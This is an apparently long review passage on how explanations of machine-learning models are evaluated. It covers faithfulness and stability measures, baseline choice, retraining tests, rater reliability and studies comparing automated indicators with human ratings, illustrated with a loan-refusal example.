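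Correlations avoid the problem of units. *Faithfulness correlation* repeatedly removes a random set of features of a fixed size and correlates the drop in output with the sum of the removed features' scores. A simpler version removes one feature at a time and correlates the drops with the scores. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) selected a measure of this kind as one well suited to tables of data, such as loan applications. For the applicant, the simpler version gives 0.99 even when the output is a probability, and it would still give 0.99 if every score were ten times too large.

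When inputs are large, faithfulness tests check only a small sample of the possible sets of input values. For images, *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) computes faithfulness correlation from 100 random sets of 7,526 values, with each set making up about 5% of the image.

### One model, three winners

The formulas can disagree completely even when nobody has made a mistake. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) construct a model with four on/off features and an output of 20 when all are on. Switching off feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. They score three explanations, computing sufficiency and comprehensiveness from each explanation's two highest-ranked features.

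| Attributions | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best on one measure. The top row lists the exact effect of removing each feature, but it scores worst on sufficiency because features 1 and 2 produce an output of only 1 unless feature 3 or 4 is also on.

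Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures test different claims. A reader can take a list of features to mean that the prediction depends on them, or that they are enough to produce it. The list doesn't show which is right, so the choice between these readings has to depend on how people will use the explanation. For example, an officer who has to tell a refused applicant what to fix mostly needs to know what the refusal depended on.

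### Inputs unlike the training data

Suppose the lender's model also used tax payments, which rise with income. Removing income alone would create a person with an average income and a high earner's tax bill. The training data contained nobody like that, so the output might change a lot because the input is unusual, not because income is missing. Blanking out patches of a photograph causes the same problem.

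*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) measured how unusual the altered images were by their distance to the nearest ordinary image in the network's internal representation. Highly unusual images accounted for 80% of the area under insertion curves, because insertion starts from an image that is entirely baseline, while fairly normal images accounted for 80% of the area under deletion curves.

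Insertion had looked like the more dependable test because its ranking of explanation methods changed much less when Picard and colleagues tried 11 different baselines. They think the unusual images explain this stability. Methods do well if they make the picture recognisable again in the fewest steps, which hardly depends on the baseline.

### Choosing the baseline

For a photograph, the baseline could be black, the average colour, random noise or a blur. Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 explanation methods on over 2,000 images and found that the methods' ranking on the deletion measure depended heavily on this choice.

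They also prove that the problem exists for linear models. Suppose a loan applicant has an income of 0.5 and a tenure of 3, which contribute 1 and 1.5 to the log-odds. If removing a feature means setting it to zero, tenure matters more. If it means adding a random amount between 0 and 1, the log-odds shift by an average of 1 for income and 0.25 for tenure, so income matters more. Setting features to zero favours methods that multiply each slope by the feature's value, while adding noise favours methods that report the slope alone.

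According to Picard and colleagues, a good baseline should remove information while keeping the input close to the training data. None of the existing baselines they tested did both. With most of them, the network confidently predicted some class even when the baseline replaced the whole image. They built a new baseline by optimising an image until it activated almost nothing in the network's second-to-last layer. The new baseline improved the trade-off, but it has to be made separately for each model.

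The baseline affects which feature counts as the reason for refusing a loan. Suppose the lender refuses an applicant with log-odds of −0.5, who has an income of 0.5, a debt of 1 and an average tenure. Compared with the average applicant, her debt lowers the log-odds by 1.5 and her income raises them by 1, so debt is the reason for the refusal. Now suppose applicants who barely qualify have an average income of 1 and an average debt of 1.2. Compared with them, her income lowers the log-odds by 1 and her debt raises them by 0.3, so income is the reason.

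US lenders must state the principal reasons for a refusal, and the official guidance gives both comparisons as examples. Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference close to the approval threshold, because the refusal notice should explain why the lender refused the loan instead of approving it and where the applicant fell short. A procedure from researchers at Wells Fargo allows such a reference, but their example uses a much stronger profile, at the 75th percentile of each feature.

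Researchers disagree about whether a test should share its baseline with the explanation method. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* replaces pixels with the dataset's average colour because some of the methods it tests use black. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, object that many attributions only have a meaning relative to their baseline, so testing them against another one can bias the result. Each concern seems valid for a different purpose. When methods are being compared, a test that uses one method's baseline is unfair to the others. The loan officer has one explanation method and wants to find its failures, so a test with a different baseline would flag explanations that are correct relative to the method's own baseline.

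### Features that share credit

Removal tests also have problems when features matter only in combination. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, so credit history and credit use each score 2, while late payments score 3 and inquiries 2.5.

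Removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 4, 4, 3 and 2.5, so the Shapley scores look wrong for the first two features. But removing those two together lowers the output by 4, which equals the sum of their Shapley scores, whereas scores of 4 and 4 would add up to 8. Whether the Shapley explanation passes therefore depends on how many features the test removes at once.

A notice limited to two reasons would name late payments and inquiries, so if the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, nothing in the notice would prompt her to check it. Removing features one at a time does not solve this problem. If a penalty applies when *either* of two features is bad, and both are, fixing only one changes nothing, so the test treats both as unimportant.

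### Retraining after removal

In 2019 Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) to address the problem of unusual inputs. The tester applies an explanation method to every training image, removes the highest-scoring pixels, and trains a new model on the altered images, so that gaps are normal for it. If the new model's accuracy is much lower than the original model's, the missing pixels must have been important. By this test, many popular explanation methods did no better than choosing pixels at random.

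Cai and colleagues think the test was at fault. Retraining measures what a new model can learn from the remaining data, while an attribution describes what the old model used. If income and tax payments carry the same information and the old model used only income, a new model trained without income will use tax payments instead and lose no accuracy, so the correct explanation will look worthless.

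Negative scores also cause a problem for ROAR. It removes the features with the highest scores first, which leaves in those with large negative scores, and these are often very informative. For example, a retrained loan model could still learn a lot from debt. In images, even pixels on the object can have negative scores, because they may support the correct class a little and other classes more.

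Cai and colleagues suggest keeping the highest-scoring features and removing the rest. In one example, they removed 90% of the pixels under both this method and ROAR. The images looked similar, but the model retrained on the highest-scoring pixels was over 20% more accurate than the one retrained under ROAR, which suggests that the explanations gave high scores to useful evidence. Removing pixels by absolute score gave an accuracy 6% below random removal, as expected if the scores were good. Other researchers kept ROAR's procedure and looked for better replacement values, but this does not reduce the computation needed for retraining.

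ROAR takes a lot of computation, since the tester has to explain the whole dataset and train several models. Cai and colleagues cut this computation by a factor of about 100 by adjusting only the network's final layer, with a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes. This also keeps the tested model closer to the original. But the result is still an accuracy over many cases. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) point out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* that ROAR cannot score an individual explanation. A lender can therefore use it to help choose an explanation method, but not to pick out a hundred applications for review.

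### How far the tests agree

Tomsett and colleagues scored four explanation methods on 10,000 small photographs. They also scored an edge detector, which traces outlines in a picture and ignores the model. The edge detector did badly, as it should, when they removed the pixels ranked most relevant first, but it got the best score when they removed those ranked least relevant first.

They also checked whether each test ranked the methods in the same order from image to image, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for random ones. The highest alpha was 0.48, below the 0.65 that researchers often treat as the minimum for reliability. Without the edge detector, which was easy to rank, the highest was 0.37.

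Different tests agreed only weakly on which explanations were good. Spearman's rho between AOPC and the one-pixel-at-a-time correlation ranged from 0.00 to 0.34, depending on the explanation method. Even between two versions of AOPC that used different kinds of replacement pixel, rho was only 0.57 to 0.77. These results come from one network and one dataset, and Tomsett and colleagues present them as proof that such tests can be unreliable, not that they always are.

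Later work is much broader. *M4* (2023), a benchmark by Li, Du and colleagues, applies one set of faithfulness measures to images and texts and to several types of network, so that results for different methods are at least comparable. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* confirmed on more methods, measures and datasets that the measures seem to capture different properties, and found that results for one dataset do not necessarily hold for another. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* examined 7,560 combinations of methods, measures, networks and data, and reported a high risk that conflicting measures make rankings unreliable. The usual advice, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* repeats, is to compute several different measures and report where they disagree.

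That advice is less useful if someone has trained the explainer to score well on the measures. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains its explainer this way, using deletion and insertion. Cai and colleagues cite the concern that such training finds the features whose removal changes the prediction most, which may not be the features the model normally relies on.

### Whether the tests notice a bad explanation

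Nobody knows the true explanation of a large network, but researchers can test a measure by making explanations worse on purpose and checking whether the score falls. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) introduces MetaQuantus, a tool that does this by adding noise to the images or to the network's weights. The measure's scores should stay the same when the noise is too slight to change the predicted class, and get worse when the noise is heavy enough to change it.

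On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Hedström and colleagues combined the results into a score from 0 to 1. Faithfulness correlation got 0.480, and pixel-flipping, a form of deletion, got 0.698. In the separate results behind its score, faithfulness correlation kept an explanation method in the same rank under slight noise 33% to 34% of the time, no better than ordering the three methods at random. Under heavy noise, it rated the explanation as worse in 47% of cases for one kind of noise and 55% for the other, close to the 50% expected by chance. The corresponding figures for pixel-flipping were 57% and 86%.

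Stability measures can also fail to detect when heavy noise has made an explanation worse. Maximum sensitivity ranked the methods very consistently under slight noise, but under heavy noise its scores worsened in 45% of cases for one kind of noise and only 2% for the other. Hedström and colleagues also warn that a measure can pass all these checks and still not measure what people want it to.

Another approach is to pair faithful explanations with ones known to be unfaithful. A measure's *diagnosticity* is the share of pairs in which it gives the faithful explanation the better score. Researchers first used diagnosticity for attributions, and *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) extends it to written explanations.

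### Comparing explanations of different predictions

Diagnosticity compares two explanations of the same prediction, but the loan officer needs to compare explanations of a thousand different predictions. This is harder because a faithfulness score depends on the case as well as the explanation.

Another applicant has an income of 2, a debt of −2 (well below average) and a tenure of 2. Her log-odds are 8, so her probability of repaying is 0.9997. Income contributes 4 to her log-odds, twice as much as for the original applicant, but removing it lowers the probability only to 0.982. Comprehensiveness is therefore 0.018 for her and 0.462 for the original applicant. Both explanations are exactly right, but if the queue puts low comprehensiveness first, the officer would see the safest applicant first.

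The same effect may appear in the results of Tomsett and colleagues. For SHAP, images with a high AOPC when the most relevant pixels were removed first also tended to have a high AOPC when the least relevant were removed first (rho = 0.77), even though a high value is good on the first test and bad on the second. The most likely explanation is that some predictions collapse easily whichever pixels are removed, and that both tests were partly measuring this.

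Working in log-odds helps only a little, since comprehensiveness becomes 4 for one applicant and 2 for the other. Faithfulness correlation in log-odds would give both a 1, which is what a review queue needs, but that measure ranked methods no better than chance in the ImageNet test.

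## What experts rate and how a proxy is tested against the ratings

Even if an indicator gave comparable scores to all thousand loan applications, researchers would still have to ask officers to rate some explanations to find out whether the lowest scores belong to the ones an officer would object to. Those ratings depend a lot on what the officers are asked.

### What "quality" means on a rating form

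In some studies, experts rate whether an explanation agrees with their own reasons. In *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023) reanalyse a study in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours with a model's help. Each of the model's suggestions came with a heatmap of the image regions that influenced it. The surgeons scored, from 0 to 10, how closely the highlighted area matched their clinical judgement.

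If experts mark their reasons in advance, a computer can measure how closely an explanation matches them. *Intersection over union* divides the number of features that both the expert and the explanation picked by the number that either picked. If the officer's reasons are income and debt, and the explanation's top two features are region and debt, the score is 1/3. Jin and colleagues cite a review of 181 papers that each presented a new explanation method and included some numerical evaluation. Plausibility was the most common criterion, used in 68 of them.

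Other forms cover clarity and satisfaction. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) offer eight statements, such as that the explanation "has sufficient detail" or is "useful to my goals", each rated on a five-point scale from strong agreement to strong disagreement. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) still uses a version of this scale. None of the eight statements covers whether the explanation is true of the model or whether the model's reasons are good, so a clear and detailed explanation could get full marks even if it were false. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) asked about plausibility separately, as one of five questions on a four-point scale.

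An explanation can also satisfy people without helping them. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, had 189 people choose the best age for hypothetical Americans to start claiming Social Security, the state pension. After each practice question, a third of the participants read an explanation that gave a real reason, for example that someone with a long life ahead should claim late because the monthly payments will be higher. Another third read an empty explanation, for example that claiming at 70 would pay the most. The rest read nothing. On a later test without any help, the average errors were 2.5 years for people who had read real reasons, 3.1 for those given empty explanations and 2.9 for those given none. Yet the two groups given explanations were equally satisfied with the program that provided them.

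The participants knew little about Social Security, and Shymanski and colleagues note some evidence that experts' ratings are more informative. But satisfaction ratings, even from experts, don't show that the explanations help them do anything. The loan officer needs to know whether the explanation gives a reason to look at the decision again, which is more specific than any of these questions.

### Swapping two labels

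A second, hypothetical lender has the same numbers in its model and data, but the column headings "income" and "region" are swapped. Its model gives region a weight of 2 and ignores income. The matching applicant's attributions still contain 2, −1.5, 0.5 and 0, but the 2 now belongs to region.

Every stability and faithfulness value stays the same, because the formulas use only the numbers in the columns. Maximum sensitivity is still 0.2 at a radius of 0.1, removing the top feature lowers the probability by 0.462, and infidelity on the log-odds is 0. But a loan officer reads the column names, and might give the first lender's explanation a 5 and the second lender's a 1.

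A formula built only from stability and faithfulness values therefore can't tell the two cases apart. If it predicts a rating of 3 for both, it is wrong by two points each time. Adding more measures of the same kind doesn't help, because their values will also be the same for both cases.

The indicators may still be useful in practice. If most lenders' models have learned sensible reasons for their decisions, unfaithful explanations will still tend to get lower ratings. But that correlation could disappear with a model that has learned poor reasons.

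Jin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a causal diagram. Researchers calculate faithfulness from the explanation and the model, and plausibility from the explanation and human reasons. Jin and colleagues therefore conclude that neither property carries information about the other once the explanation is given. But triage compares many different explanations, and only data can show whether the two properties are correlated across them.

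Measures of plausibility have the opposite weakness. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that they compare an explanation with prior human knowledge, which doesn't depend on the model. They would give the second lender's explanation a lower score even though it is exactly right.

### When a low rating is useful

The second lender would surely want to know that its model decides loans by region, but it can only learn this from an explanation that looks wrong. An explainer tuned to please loan officers would give income as the reason instead. Jin and colleagues cite an experiment in which misleading explanations of this kind increased 47 law students' trust in an unfair bail model.

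This is a large part of Jacovi and Goldberg's case for keeping faithfulness separate from plausibility. They also object to scoring faithfulness against the correct answers or against reasons people supplied, because an explanation method should work on the model's mistakes too. Their follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue.

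Faithfulness scores and ratings therefore reveal different problems in the review queue. If the queue puts the least faithful explanations first, the officer will mostly find failures of the explainer. The second lender's region-based decisions would come last, because their explanations are perfectly faithful. But if the software falsely names income as the reason for a region-based decision, the officer will probably approve the explanation, and only a faithfulness test has a chance of catching the error. A weak correlation between faithfulness and ratings may not be a fault in either, but it does rule out using one in place of the other.

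Plausibility also doesn't necessarily help people catch wrong predictions. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and a doctor 75%, and the doctor accepts the model's suggestion whenever its explanation looks plausible. If plausibility is unrelated to whether the suggestion is right, the doctor accepts right and wrong suggestions at the same rate. The pair will then be right between 75% and 80% of the time, assuming the doctor does no better than usual on the rejected cases. Jin and colleagues prove more generally that the pair can outperform both the doctor and the model only if wrong predictions tend to get less plausible explanations.

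Their earlier findings are mixed. On two medical imaging tasks, they found no statistical difference in plausibility between the explanations of right and wrong predictions. On a brain-tumour task, plausibility correlated at about 0.3 to 0.4 with the probability the model assigned to the correct grade.

### Convincing maps that ignore the model

High ratings can mislead too. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested saliency maps, which are attributions that highlight the pixels an image classifier supposedly relied on. They replaced the classifier's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. This eventually removed everything the network had learned, so an explanation that depended on that learning should have changed completely.

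The plain gradient and GradCAM, which works from the network's last convolutional layer, both changed. Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, did not change, and neither did Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with GradCAM.

Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes between a baseline and the input, gave a less clear result. In the map for a photograph of a junco, the bird's outline was still visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of layers. The rank correlation with the original map also stayed high if they ignored the signs of the scores. With signs included, it fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers, a change that a person looking at the map would have missed.

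In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a new network on images with shuffled labels. It memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than guessing on new images. When they used Guided Backpropagation to explain this network's output for a handwritten digit, the map still gave positive scores to most of the digit, which looks like a sensible explanation even though the network had not learned to recognise digits.

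An edge detector uses no model, yet its maps closely resemble those of some saliency methods. People can see what is in the picture, so a map that traces the object seems to explain the prediction well. If experts rated these maps highly and a faithfulness measure scored them low, the low score would be correct.

The verdicts on particular methods are less certain than this warning. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the weight test's results depend on the data. It uses images with more than one object, only one of which determines the label. On these images, Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object and its maps differed from those for a random network, so it passed the test.

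### How far raters agree

If two experts disagree about which explanations are bad, a proxy cannot match both of their judgements. Researchers usually measure agreement between raters with the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the things rated. The rest comes from the raters' habits and from noise. The ICC is 1 if all the raters give the same ratings and close to 0 if their ratings share almost no information.

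Most published figures for agreement among experts are low. In *Performance Evaluation of Open-Source Large Language Models for Assisting Pathology Report Writing* (2026), five pathologists and three clinicians rated explanatory texts written by several language models. The highest single-rater ICC was 0.138 among the pathologists and 0.226 among the clinicians. In *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (2026), seven experts, four of them control engineers, rated explanations of an automatic controller's decisions. Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance agreement, was 0.26 for clarity, 0.14 for trust and 0.12 for accuracy, where one might hope for the most agreement. The paper reports that the experts agreed more on which explanation was best than on how good each one was.

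Averaging over several raters helps because some of the noise cancels out. With k raters, the reliability of the average is

k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

For the five pathologists, this is 0.69/1.552, or 0.444, which is the figure the paper reports.

In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) asked nine people, some experts and some beginners, to rate a system that answers questions about the parts of a neural network. On five-point scales, experts gave lower average ratings than beginners, at 3.76 against 4.17 for one network and 3.75 against 4.40 for another. The reliability of a single rater's scores, measured by the intraclass correlation, averaged just 0.066 and 0.060. At 0.066, it would take about 15 raters for their average score to reach a reliability of 0.5.

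Chouman and colleagues attribute these low figures to the experts' stricter standards, and note that two raters were within one point of each other more than 75% of the time. This level of agreement is weak reassurance when the average rating is about 4 out of 5. If a quarter of ratings were 3, half were 4 and a quarter were 5, two people choosing at random in those proportions would be within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

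Experts also judge explanations differently from beginners. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which a layperson may find convincing but a doctor may recognise as flawed. They add that a decision can have several valid explanations, so experts may disagree without any of them being wrong.

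Adding more raters will not fix a disagreement of that kind. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports an extreme case, though its three experts rated a mental-health chatbot's replies rather than explanations. Alpha was −0.203 for their ratings of how well the chatbot handled boundaries and disclaimers. When one expert gave a high score, the others tended to give low ones, so averaging the scores would not reflect any expert's opinion.

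### Why noisy ratings lower the correlation

Suppose each rating is the explanation's real quality plus random noise. Reliability is then the share of the ratings' variance that comes from real quality. The noise has no connection with the indicator, so it adds to the spread of the ratings without adding to their agreement with the indicator. The result is

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

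If the ratings have a reliability of 0.5, an indicator with a true correlation of 0.6 will show an observed correlation of about 0.42, and even a perfect indicator would reach only 0.71. With a single pathologist's ratings, which have a reliability of 0.138, a perfect indicator would reach 0.37. Noise in the indicator lowers the observed correlation further. If the indicator has a reliability of 0.8 across reruns of the explainer, the correlation of 0.42 falls to 0.38.

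These figures are for Pearson correlations, but noise weakens rank correlations and pulls AUROC towards 0.5 in much the same way. They also assume that the noise is random. A constant difference in strictness between raters lowers the ICC but not the correlation if every rater scores every explanation, so a ceiling calculated from the ICC can be too low.

A low correlation between a proxy and expert ratings is hard to interpret unless the study also reports the reliability of the ratings. If the reliability is 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.15 corresponds to a true correlation of 0.21, which is still weak. If the reliability is 0.066, it corresponds to 0.58, and the proxy might be quite good. At a reliability of 0.5, two comparable experts' ratings correlate at 0.5, but a proxy with a true correlation of 0.8 would reach 0.57 and so predict an expert's ratings better than a second expert's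 ratings would.

### Ranking explanations or ranking methods

An indicator has *method-level agreement* if it ranks explanation methods as people do, and *case-level agreement* if it ranks individual explanations as people do. Only case-level agreement is useful to the loan officer, who has a thousand explanations from a single method.

A study that pools explanations from several methods can easily mistake one for the other. Here are eight invented explanations, four from each of two methods, listed in matching order.

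| Method | Indicator | Expert rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 2, 1, 1, 2 |
| B | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 5, 4, 4, 5 |

Across all eight, the correlation between indicator and rating is 0.87, but within each method it is 0. The indicator would help a lender choose method B, the better one, over method A. Once the lender has chosen B, the indicator is no better than picking cases at random. Researchers can calculate the correlation separately for each method to avoid assuming that a high overall correlation also holds within each one.

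The same thing can happen when a study pools different models. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) finds that language models that write more faithful explanations also tend to write more plausible ones, and that larger models score higher on both. The paper includes a caution that it compares few models. Because each data point is a whole model, the result doesn't show that the more faithful of two explanations from the same model will be the more plausible one.

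People can agree on which explanation method is better overall but disagree about individual cases. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026), four specialist clinicians compared two explanations of a predicted risk of death for each of 50 intensive-care stays. A language model wrote both explanations, one from the output of the paper's new method and the other from the output of Integrated Gradients. When asked which had the better reasoning in terms of clinical concepts, the majority chose the new method for 39 stays and Integrated Gradients for 4, with 7 ties.

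The clinicians' agreement on individual pairs was close to chance. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement, was 0.04 for clinical concepts, 0.18 for usefulness in deciding what to do next and −0.06 for faithfulness. Yeo and colleagues attribute this partly to ties, since one clinician called 45 of the 50 pairs a tie on faithfulness and another called none. They note that when two clinicians both picked a side on clinical concepts, they picked the same one 68% of the time. But each clinician preferred the new method overall. If all four had picked it at their usual rates regardless of the patient, they would have agreed about 64% of the time.

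## Studies comparing indicators with ratings of attributions and counterfactuals

Early studies that compared indicators with people's responses mostly measured task success (such as whether someone labelled an image correctly), not opinion. Most also compared explanation methods rather than individual explanations, so their results are little help in choosing which of a thousand explanations an officer should read.

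### Early studies of images and text

In *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, Biessmann and Refiano (2019) asked 62 crowd workers whether the faces in photographs were happy or angry. At first the workers saw only the 5% of pixels that an explanation method ranked highest, then gradually more, up to 60%. A method did well if people could recognise the emotion from few pixels. The automatic indicator was the emotion classifier's performance on the same masked images, much like an insertion curve.

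People did best with Guided Backpropagation and worst with the plain gradient. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the inputs to each neuron, came in between. The classifier's performance did not clearly distinguish the three methods. Biessmann and Refiano (2021) report the same experiment again in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* and conclude that indicators computed without people do not represent what makes an explanation useful to them.

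There are two reasons to be careful with this result. Guided Backpropagation's maps did not change when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network, so it may have done best because it traces faces well. The classifier was also poor, so there was little good reasoning for any method to reveal. It was right about 59% of the time on the happy and angry faces, when always answering "happy" would have been right 61% of the time. When the classifier was wrong, workers gave the same wrong answer more often with Guided Backpropagation than with the other methods.

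Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether heatmaps teach people to predict a classifier's output. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's answers and heatmaps, then predicted its answers on seven new images without heatmaps. A heatmap method's *utility* is its users' accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who trained without heatmaps, so a value above 1 means the heatmaps helped. The study recruited 1,150 people and covered six methods and three tasks.

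The first task used a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the background. GradCAM raised people's average accuracy from about 62% to 82%, a utility of 1.34, while the plain gradient tied for last, with 1.06. The second task was to tell apart the leaves of two plant families, and there the plain gradient tied for first, with 1.13. No method helped on the third task, separating kit foxes from red foxes.

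Colin and colleagues compared these utilities with a deletion-based faithfulness score. The relationship was weak and possibly negative, and some of the least useful methods had the best faithfulness scores. However, each task had only six data points, one per method. With six points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

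Visual similarity between the highlighted parts of the two classes predicted failure better. A heatmap shows where the classifier found its evidence but not what the evidence was. If it highlights a fox's ears, people still don't know which ear shape indicates which species. An explanation can therefore be faithful and still leave out the information someone needs.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, compared individual explanations. They showed 320 lay people a photograph with a classifier's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some groups also saw a heatmap. The indicators measured how well each heatmap matched a box a person had drawn around the object. They included intersection over union and the *pointing game*, which checks whether the highest-scoring pixel falls inside the box. These indicators measure something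 closer to plausibility than to faithfulness, and none measures stability.

For GradCAM on ImageNet photographs, the correlations between the indicators and people's accuracy ranged from 0.15 to 0.22. For GradCAM on photographs of dog breeds, and for a second method on both datasets, they were between −0.12 and 0.07. But each combination of image and heatmap received only about two answers, so the measured accuracy for one image was usually 0%, 50% or 100%. With measurements this noisy, only a strong relationship would be detectable.

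People could also do the task without a good explanation. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, they were right about 85% of the time without heatmaps and roughly 87% to 89% of the time with them. That range includes heatmaps from a program that finds the main object in a picture without using the classifier. If such heatmaps help about as much as real explanations, people's success on this task is not a good test of faithfulness. Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 machine-learning experts. The five who used GradCAM were right 68% of the time, and the six who saw three similar training images instead were right 77%.

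*More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021), an early text study, compared highlighting single words with highlighting whole sentences. Sentence highlights changed less when the researchers reran SHAP or retrained the model, and people labelled texts more accurately with them. Stability therefore agreed with task success, but the study compared only two formats. Whole sentences also keep the context that a reader needs, so people might have found them more helpful even if they had been less stable.

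### Setting the correctness on purpose

In all these studies, methods that differed in faithfulness also produced heatmaps that looked different. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by controlling how correct the explanations were. Its 200 participants saw wavy lines, each containing either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B), disguised by random bumps of about the same size. A heatmap showed them where to look, and they had to predict which class a simulated AI would choose. Because the AI was simulated, the researchers knew the correct explanation of every answer.

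Each person saw heatmaps at one level of correctness, meaning the share of the highlighted region that covered the real peak or valley. Everyone had 20 practice attempts with feedback, then 20 test attempts without it.

| Correctness of the heatmaps | Average accuracy on the test |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing gives a score of 50%. Scores fell by a statistically significant amount when correctness dropped from 85% to 70%, but the comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Scores did not differ meaningfully between 70% and 55% correctness, where most people were close to guessing. Lower correctness mainly reduced the number of people who worked out the rule. Nobody in the 70% and 55% groups scored above 75%.

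Correctness does matter, and the published averages and standard deviations imply a correlation of about 0.35 between the correctness of the heatmaps and a person's accuracy. In this experiment the researchers knew the correctness exactly and varied it widely. A faithfulness score for real explanations estimates correctness with error, often over a narrower range, so it would probably correlate less with any one person's performance. Baer and colleagues make a similar point about earlier studies, in which methods often differed little in faithfulness.

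People's ratings of the explanations correlated with their own accuracy only in the group that saw fully correct heatmaps. A study of opinions could therefore miss an effect that a study of task success would find.

### Metrics for counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual doesn't rank features, so researchers cannot test it with a deletion curve. They use different indicators, usually called metrics. *CEL* (2026), a software library and benchmark, uses four: validity, proximity, sparsity and plausibility. *Validity* means that the changed input gets the desired prediction, which researchers can check by running the model once. *Plausibility* in this field usually means that the changed input resembles real data, not that a person would accept it as a reason.

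Liedeker and colleagues compared seven metrics with people's ratings. All seven apply to counterfactuals that are already valid.

| Metric | How it is calculated | Supposedly better |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | Number of features changed | Low |
| Proximity | Sum of the sizes of the changes | Low |
| Closeness | Average distance to the five nearest training cases | Low |
| Diversity | How unrelated the changed features are to one another, averaged over pairs | High |
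| Oracle score | Probability of the new class according to the model, times its probability according to a second model | High |
| Trust score | Distance to the nearest other class, divided by distance to the new class | High |
| Completeness | Share of the SHAP importance of the top five features that belongs to the changed features | High |

The names of these measures can mislead. A high value for "sparsity" means that many features changed, and the "trust score" is a ratio of distances that does not measure trust. If a counterfactual is 1 unit from the nearest training cases in its new class and 1.5 units from the nearest ones in any other class, its trust score is 1.5.

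The metrics often favour different counterfactuals. Suppose the toy lender refuses an applicant with an average income, a debt of 1 and a tenure of 1, whose log-odds are therefore −1. She could get the loan in any of these ways:

| Change | Sparsity | Proximity | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise income by just over 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Cut debt by just over 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Raise income by 0.3 and cut debt by 0.27 | 2 | 0.57 | 0.75 |

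The first option is the closest, but its completeness is 0. Her income is average, so its SHAP score is 0, even though raising it would get her the loan. Debt accounts for 1.5 of the 2 units of SHAP importance, so changing it gives a completeness of 0.75. Which of the three options would a person prefer?

### Seven metrics against people's ratings

Liedeker and colleagues used three datasets. The models predicted whether a mushroom is poisonous, which of seven weight categories a person belongs to, and whether a patient has heart disease. One method generated all the counterfactuals by searching for a changed input close to both the original and typical examples of the target class. It found valid counterfactuals for only 755 of 1,625 test mushrooms and 25 of 60 heart patients.

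The researchers chose 85 counterfactuals for rating: 30 about mushrooms, 30 about weight and all 25 about heart disease. For the two larger datasets, they grouped the explanations by their metric values and sampled from every group to cover a wide range of values, because a correlation is hard to detect when a metric barely varies.

The 167 participants came from an online panel and had no tested expertise in the three subjects. Each rated 12 explanations, so each explanation received about 24 sets of ratings. The five questions covered perceived accuracy, understandability, plausibility, sufficiency of detail and satisfaction. Participants tended to answer all five similarly, so Liedeker and colleagues also averaged the answers into a combined quality score. The study measured participants' opinions and compared individual explanations from one method.

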